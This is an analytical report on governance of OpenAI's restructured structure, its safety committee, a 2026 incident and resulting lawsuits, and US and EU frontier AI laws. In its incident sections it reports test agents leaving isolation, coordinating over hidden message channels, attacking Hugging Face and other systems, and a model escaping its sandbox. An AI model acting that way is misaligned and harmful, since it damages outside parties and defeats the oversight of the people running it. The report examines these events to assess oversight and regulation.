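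| 20 | The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those transactions | No known use | No mark |
| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes | No known case under the memorandum | No mark |

The clauses that OpenAI has clearly kept are mostly about who holds which position or power. Clauses about how those people use their positions are much harder to check from outside. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI more harshly on paragraph 8 than the table does, marking it "potentially noncompliant" because the year's safety incidents cast doubt on the company's priorities. But those incidents don't show that directors weighed profit against safety, which the clause forbids.

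#### The annual report

The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. Whether OpenAI has published it is unconfirmed. Paragraph 17 requires a fully public report from the for-profit company, so the Foundation's grant announcements don't count.

Not For Private Gain lists eight topics the report should cover when it appears, including which decisions OpenAI treats as "safety and security" decisions, when the SSC has used its powers, and what money and staff the SSC has. The coalition also wants to know how OpenAI would carry out its 2018 charter promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the charter, but it doesn't require the report to cover any of these topics, so a report that discloses little could satisfy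 the clause.

#### Limits on access and enforcement

Paragraphs 18 to 20 of the memorandum require senior OpenAI staff to be available to the California attorney general's office every quarter and to provide "timely information". The memorandum gives the office no right to inspect the company, for example by reading test logs or interviewing engineers. The Foundation pays for outside experts only when they review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice, so California couldn't use that money to have specialists examine a failed safety test.

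The memorandum also lists no penalties. If OpenAI never published an annual report, the attorney general's office could raise this at the next quarterly meeting and, if nothing happened, ask the San Francisco court to order publication. It would probably win, because a missing report is easy to prove. If the company's directors let a risky test go ahead partly because a delay would cost revenue, that would breach paragraph 8, the rule that matters most for safety. But paragraph 8 is among the hardest rules to enforce, because the state would have to prove the directors' motives, and board minutes seldom record improper ones.

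California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI turned out to have misled the attorney general's office during the review, the attorney general could also argue that the promise no longer held.

### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's work comes from testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Besides the two formal requests to delay models, Kolter described many other times when the committee had delayed a model by asking for information before a final review. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said there had been no pushback.

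This is good evidence that the committee does real work, but weaker evidence of its power, since nobody resisted. A harder test would be the SSC refusing to approve a model that the company badly wanted to release on a certain date, and no such case is public.

The committee also seems to have very little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

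Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's role differently at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His answer fairly describes where the safety researchers work, but it leaves out an important duty of the Foundation. The restructuring agreements make one of its committees responsible for overseeing that work.

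Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The paragraph doesn't mention the SSC, so the *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the requirement when it says the memorandum makes the Foundation staff that committee properly. The Foundation could still obtain a staff for the SSC by insisting on one, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide the staff.

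A committee without staff depends on what the company tells it. Under paragraph 10, Kolter, the SSC's chair, receives everything the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety and security information the board gets. This access doesn't help if a warning stops with an engineer or a middle manager and never reaches the board.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In the summer of 2026, warnings arose well below board level. The dates that follow come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and on journalism.

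- May 12: Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages as early as May but did not understand their significance.
- June 27: OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- July 4: The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, and the message board disappeared as a side effect.
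- July 7: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found another way to communicate at about the same time.
- July 9 to 13: Hugging Face's logs recorded about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced the breach, which it had also reported to law enforcement. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests.
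- July 20: OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the software platform GitHub. OpenAI had paused that model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.
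- August 26: OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a short independent investigation.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, because people who test hacking agents see odd behavior all the time. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which may explain why this one did not stand out. Still, the staff had reason to stop even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. By July 4 they knew that agents in a supposedly closed environment had behaved suspiciously and crashed a server, yet the evaluations were running again three days later.

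It is less clear that anyone broke the restructuring agreements. The coalition argues that the attorneys general secured commitments about exactly these kinds of decisions. But paragraph 8 binds directors, and according to the public account, responders made the June 27 decision, not the board. Paragraph 11 mentions halting the *release* of a model, but nobody was releasing one here. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that OpenAI said the prototype was never meant for the public.

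Paragraph 9 comes closest, because it gives the SSC oversight of safety practices in model development as well as deployment, and OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The public hasn't seen the SSC's contract, so it can't tell whether tests like that require the committee's approval. If they do, OpenAI either obtained it or broke the agreement. If the contract covers only releases, the most dangerous event in OpenAI's history so far fell outside the committee's approval right.

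Nor has OpenAI disclosed whether the committee knew about the message board, heard of the advice of June 27 or had any say in restarting the evaluations on July 7. Kolter's testimony doesn't help, because it dates from May 12, the day the agents began to use the board. An attorney general could settle most of this with a short list of documents:

1. the contract between the Foundation and the company that sets out the SSC's approval right
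2. the SSC's minutes and written requests from May to August 2026
3. every report on the incident that reached the SSC or the company's board, with the date it arrived

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report some critical safety incidents to the state, but OpenAI didn't have to report this one, according to KQED, partly because nobody died or was injured. Officials who wanted more information than OpenAI chose to publish had to use subpoenas.

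### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, 2026, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, he sued OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and 100 people or organizations that the state has not yet named.

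#### The two claims

The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was ignoring its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped.

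A deception claim lets a court examine some of OpenAI's voluntary commitments. A lab does not have to make promises about how it tests models, but if it publicly describes its safeguards and the description is false, it may have deceived its customers. One drawback is that a lab with a cautious legal department may respond by publishing less.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms or endangers many people at once. Governments have used it against polluters and makers of lead paint. The state argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is exposed to OpenAI's experiments and should not have to pay for protection from them. A break-in at one company would be weak grounds for a public nuisance claim, so the other incidents matter. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign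 government databases containing sensitive health information. According to EconoTimes, the complaint cites thousands of packages that agents uploaded to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and about 17,000 edits to a wiki.

#### "Over 80 times"

The state's complaint makes a new allegation, that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control or how many tests it ran. Eighty visits to forbidden websites would be much less serious than eighty attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that its replies to the subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

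If that is accurate, legal compulsion has so far produced a figure but few of the records behind it. That is still more than the public had learned from OpenAI's own reports.

#### Remedies

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

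The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face were. Even the larger sum is small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A court order is the more serious threat, since a judge could, for example, require working monitors on every test of a hacking agent and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ran a test without them.

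Suing the Foundation could conflict with the attorney general's duty to protect its assets, because any money the Foundation had to pay would come out of charitable funds. An order requiring it to supervise the company more closely would avoid that problem.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

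The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition argues that OpenAI's case was worse because its agents found and exploited unknown flaws and coordinated with one another, while the other two incidents came from configuration errors linked to an outside vendor. Other labs' failures are a good reason to investigate those labs too, but they are a weak defense for OpenAI, particularly if it missed its own warnings for two months. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

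#### Whether the case relies on the memorandum or SB 53

Neither the memorandum nor SB 53 seems to be the main basis of the complaint. Its cover cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the introduction to the state's case mentions neither document. Both could still support the case. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat breaches of other laws as "unlawful" practices, and the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a developer's failure to follow its published framework, which is one kind of SB 53 violation.

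Bonta probably had practical reasons not to start with the memorandum. It has no penalties, and its strictest rule concerns what directors may think about, whereas the state can show deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its records. The memorandum also doesn't protect OpenAI from a deception case, since paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

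States besides California have also taken action against OpenAI. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, with an 83-page complaint that also named Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By November, at least eight states had lawsuits against OpenAI, Boone reported. The states allege that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

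A coalition of 42 attorneys general is also investigating the company. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that New York served a subpoena in June for documents on advertising, user data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The investigation began before the Hugging Face attack became public, and most of its subjects have little to do with dangerous capabilities, but the request for internal policies is broad enough to cover some of the same documents.

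The attack led to further demands. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This is a sensible first step for any regulator, because companies routinely delete logs and chat messages, and the state only has to send a letter. States also urged OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe, MyChesCo reported. This was only a request, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) went further and announced a subpoena on August 24.

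Official announcements about the incident need the same careful reading as a lab's. Alabama's attorney general described OpenAI as having "unleashed" an experimental model, and Pennsylvania's said the company had "released" it. Both words suggest a deliberate act, but the model escaped from an internal test. That difference could matter in court, where carelessness and intent are separate questions.

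On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. OpenAI has objected to being singled out, and the investigation partly addresses that objection because Anthropic has to respond too.

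All these officials are using laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. They can therefore act without waiting for a new statute, including against labs that no charity controls. But under these laws they mostly act after harm has occurred, and each must frame a safety failure as a claim about consumers, deception or nuisance. The information they collect usually stays confidential unless a lawsuit or settlement discloses it, so officials in 42 states may soon know a good deal about OpenAI that its users do not.

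### What critics want attorneys general to do next

Not For Private Gain makes most of its requests to OpenAI and asks the attorneys general to monitor whether the company meets them. An attorney general who wanted to do more could press for three changes.

#### Publish the SSC's contract

OpenAI could publish the contract terms that define the committee's approval right. This would put little burden on the company and would let outsiders check whether it complies with paragraph 9. The attorney general should be able to enforce the contract without publication, because paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to provide the state with a copy. OpenAI could redact any details of security procedures and still publish the definition of "safety and security" and the list of actions that need approval, which are unlikely to help an attacker.

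#### Give the committee its own staff

The case for hiring staff is strong after the summer of 2026, when part-time directors were supposed to oversee tests involving more than a thousand agents. The Foundation could afford the staff, since in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

One objection, based on Taylor's division of labor, is that a second safety team would duplicate the company's own and slow the company down. Independence is also a problem, because staff whom the company lends to the Foundation under paragraph 13 would be checking colleagues and would presumably return to them afterwards. People the Foundation hired and paid itself would be freer to disagree, though they would still need access to the company's systems.

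An attorney general can't simply order any of this, because the memorandum sets no staffing level for the SSC. The office could ask about staff at the regular meetings. To go to court, it would need to make the more ambitious argument that directors who leave the committee without help are neglecting the duty of care in paragraph 5.

#### Reduce the overlap between the boards

Christiano's appointment met the requirement in paragraph 14 about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* rightly calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Its publishers told Bonta in May 2026 that the structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum's remedy is modest. It requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual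 training on their duties from outside lawyers and the for-profit company's own compliance chief.

But a Foundation board made up of outsiders might know less and command less loyalty among the staff, while directors who also sit on the company's board hear about problems early and can act on them directly. OpenAI's board was formally independent in November 2023 and still lost the fight over firing Sam Altman. One compromise would be a Foundation board with a majority of members who don't sit on the company's board, plus its own lawyers and the observation rights that Kolter and Christiano already have.

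OpenAI has met its obligation on this point, so the attorneys general would need a new occasion to ask for more, which the planned stock-market listing may provide. If the listing requires a charter amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's Class N shares, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice and all the material facts before consenting. Bonta's office could not veto the amendment, but it would have time to negotiate or go to court.

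## Writing and enforcing laws for frontier AI developers

A few laws now apply specifically to frontier developers, in addition to the general laws that attorneys general used against OpenAI in 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

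Hard bargaining narrowed the American laws. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators passed SB 53 a year later by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment rewriting it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version has lower fines than the original proposal and omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

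The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, has no such protection.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
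|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027. Framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also have over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations, with heavier duties for models that pose systemic risks |
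| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | Without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
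| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

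### Whom to cover

Legislators have to decide which companies a law covers before anyone knows what those companies' next models can do, so all four laws use computing power as a rough proxy for danger. The three American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of their duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

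The revenue test spares small companies from some duties, but it also spares well-funded companies with little revenue. A startup that had raised $5 billion but had no customers could train a model above the threshold without needing a safety framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and publish a basic report if it released the model. But the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so none of the three states could use them to fine the startup, even for hiding an incident. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks later and that another law might be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

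The EU has no revenue test. It treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties at that level are light. A provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model above 10²⁵ operations. The imaginary startup would have these heavier duties as soon as it put its model on the European market.

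Any threshold based on computing power will misclassify some models. For example, a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. But a threshold based on measured abilities would be worse, because a company could avoid the law by not testing its models.

### What to require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.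 It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

None of the three laws defines how much risk is too much. They require a developer to describe its thresholds but let the developer choose them. New York's law is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's office must also approve any schedule for reporting on internal use that is less frequent than quarterly. In California, the developer can set another schedule itself, as long as it is reasonable.

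In the EU, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what this involves (European Commission, 2026). Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

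The most important difference between the two approaches is that the AI Office can tell a lab its safeguards are too weak, while California's attorney general can only ask whether the lab did what it wrote. The European approach demands much more of officials, who have to know what adequate safeguards for a new model look like when the labs disagree about it, whereas officials in California mainly need to read carefully.

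### What developers must report, and how fast

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, materializes and causes harm
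- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other incidents, California allows 15 days and the other two states allow 72 hours.

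The shorter reporting deadline that makes New York and Illinois look much stricter would probably have made no difference after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. A prosecutor would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that this had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Legislators who want to hear about the next such attack should widen the definition of a reportable incident before they shorten the deadline, for example by adding any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside the developer's control.

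The two states' deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that is slow to understand what happened gets more time. New York's 72 hours can start once a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Under New York's wording, a regulator could at least argue about what OpenAI should have concluded that day.

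In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured.

The public will learn little from any of these reports. All three states exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymized, aggregated summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a flaw that attackers could still use. But with so few frontier developers, officials may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

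### Who enforces the law

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Citizens, competitors and victims cannot sue under these laws, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

New York has done the most to set up long-term oversight. Its new office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. Large developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs, so it does not depend on the legislature for its budget. The office could require developers to explain what went wrong after each incident without waiting for a new statute. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power to write regulations.

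New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement contains nothing about safety. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

#### The EU's first inquiries

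The AI Office has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, impose fines and order providers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office is meant to start with a request for information and escalate from there. A provider that ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer can be fined for that alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A similar power would be useful in California, where the attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

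The office sent its first requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

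The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the labs' tests. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer only a test, or that the duty to control a model begins before its release. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strong powers do not apply to the most serious incident so far. The American state laws explicitly cover development and internal use, but their penalties are small.

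Staffing also limits the European Commission's AI Office. Before its full powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Forty people can read a lot of documents, but it is doubtful that they can test frontier models from several companies that each release new ones every few months.

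### What a breach costs

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in about $128,000 a minute. At that rate:

- California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue.
- The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes.
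- A year without a disclosure statement, at $1,000 a day, costs less than three minutes.
- The EU's maximum is 3% of annual turnover. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

The Act, however, bases the European fine on turnover in the *preceding* financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, and a year at that pace would make the maximum fine about $170 million. When a company grows this fast, a fine based on last year's revenue lags behind its current revenue, but it is still far larger than any the states can impose.

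American fines are small compared with what a delay could cost a developer. If holding back a model for two weeks cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $26 million, or 26 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. A company that cared only about money would release the model even if it were certain to be caught. The state could try to count several violations, but it would need many more to change that decision.

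Besides fines, the threat of losing sales can deter labs. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September 2026 that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases. If a lab with Anthropic's revenue made a hypothetical fifth of its sales in the EU, losing those sales for one month would cost it more than $1 billion, and some of those customers might never return.

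SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, but a violation can have other consequences. California's attorney general can seek a court order under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he has done against OpenAI. A lawsuit also forces a company to hand over internal documents. For a company about to sell shares to the public, a finding that it broke a safety law could matter more than any of the sums above, because investors would want to know what else it had neglected.

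These deterrents work only if officials are willing to use them. AI developers know that a recall would anger European businesses that had built their products on the model.

### The first dispute over SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation is simple to check by comparing OpenAI's commitments with its system cards. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to assess each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards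 for these releases contain no tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, for which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, Critical. It doesn't work well for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI's agents had demonstrated this danger two months earlier.

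If the Midas Project's account is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to show that it complied with SB 53. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not comply with its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, it probably broke the law's requirement to publish summaries of its assessments and their results with each new model. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe and justify them. OpenAI's best defense may be that the Preparedness Framework evaluations were the required assessments under another name. A court would then have to compare the two documents category by category.

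The maximum penalty depends on what counts as a violation. For three releases, it would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each release is missing four tiers and each missing tier counts separately. Anthropic takes in $12 million of revenue in about an hour and a half.

Critics had made a similar complaint in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. They argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against it acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Not For Private Gain cites the dispute as one reason for calling OpenAI's compliance inconsistent. The dispute is weaker evidence than the missing tiers because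 it depends on how one reads a sentence in OpenAI's own framework, which the company can change.

By early December 2026, the attorney general had not publicly brought a penalty case under SB 53 over either complaint. His lawsuit of November 16 concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on other laws. He has not necessarily rejected the complaints, because an investigation can stay confidential for a long time. But a claim about missing tiers needs only two public documents as evidence, and bringing one would be an inexpensive way to show that the state intends to enforce the law.

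### What a law based on a company's own framework can catch

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune about the companies' frameworks, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The table shows how this applies to some cases close to OpenAI's.

| What a large developer does | Can California fine it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Promises a risk tier for every model and assigns none | Yes, for failing to comply with its framework |
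| Assigns the tiers and leaves the results out of its public report without explanation | Yes, for failing to publish a compliant document |
| Describes safeguards against catastrophic risk that it has in fact switched off | Yes, if the statement is materially false. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt |
| Deletes a promise to halt and goes on training | No, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
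| Runs a dangerous test that its framework allows | No |
| Writes that it "may" consult outside experts and consults nobody | No |

The rule against false statements is broader than the rest of the law because it covers any claim a developer makes, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises the halt, but the state could still act if OpenAI falsely claimed to have made it. A prosecutor might also argue that the Preparedness Framework is a "frontier AI framework" under the statute, since it is a documented set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, though no court has decided whether it is.

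Like a deception claim, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, since breaking a precise commitment could cost them up to $1 million and breaking a vague one could cost nothing. The duty to publish still has some value, because a company that could once drop a commitment silently must now give a public reason, which journalists, investors and rivals can quote.

Legislators could close part of the gap without deciding how safe a model must be. They could require the framework to include certain elements, such as a measurable threshold and a stated response for each risk. They could also require a company to publish any weakening of the framework some weeks before it takes effect, so that the company could not loosen a rule at the last minute for a model that would otherwise break it.

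### Proposals that go further

#### Amodei's outline

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more ambitious law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026). It would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices, and it would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

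Mandatory risk assessment is the least controversial requirement, because the large labs already assess their models and the EU requires them to. Critics usually object that assessments turn into paperwork. Assessments are more useful if someone outside the lab can reject them, but few governments employ people who could do that well.

The power to block training would cover a case the state laws leave out, in which a company follows its own rules but the rules are too weak. It would also be easy to misuse. An official would have to decide before the training run, when nobody can measure what the model will be able to do, so the decision would rest on forecasts. A government could also block a company for political reasons or spare one it favored. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that danger, though the court would also have to rely on forecasts.

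The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the research that produces the next one. How much it slows a lab depends on the pace of development. If a lab needs 120 days to get from one generation to the next, and none of the wait overlaps with other work, a delay of 60 to 90 days makes each generation take 50% to 75% longer. Developers in countries without such a law would not have to wait. Regulators would also have to define "much stronger" and find out whether a model was helping with research inside a private company, where AI already writes most of the code.

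David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Anthropic's rivals at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the established firms evidently expected to cope with one.

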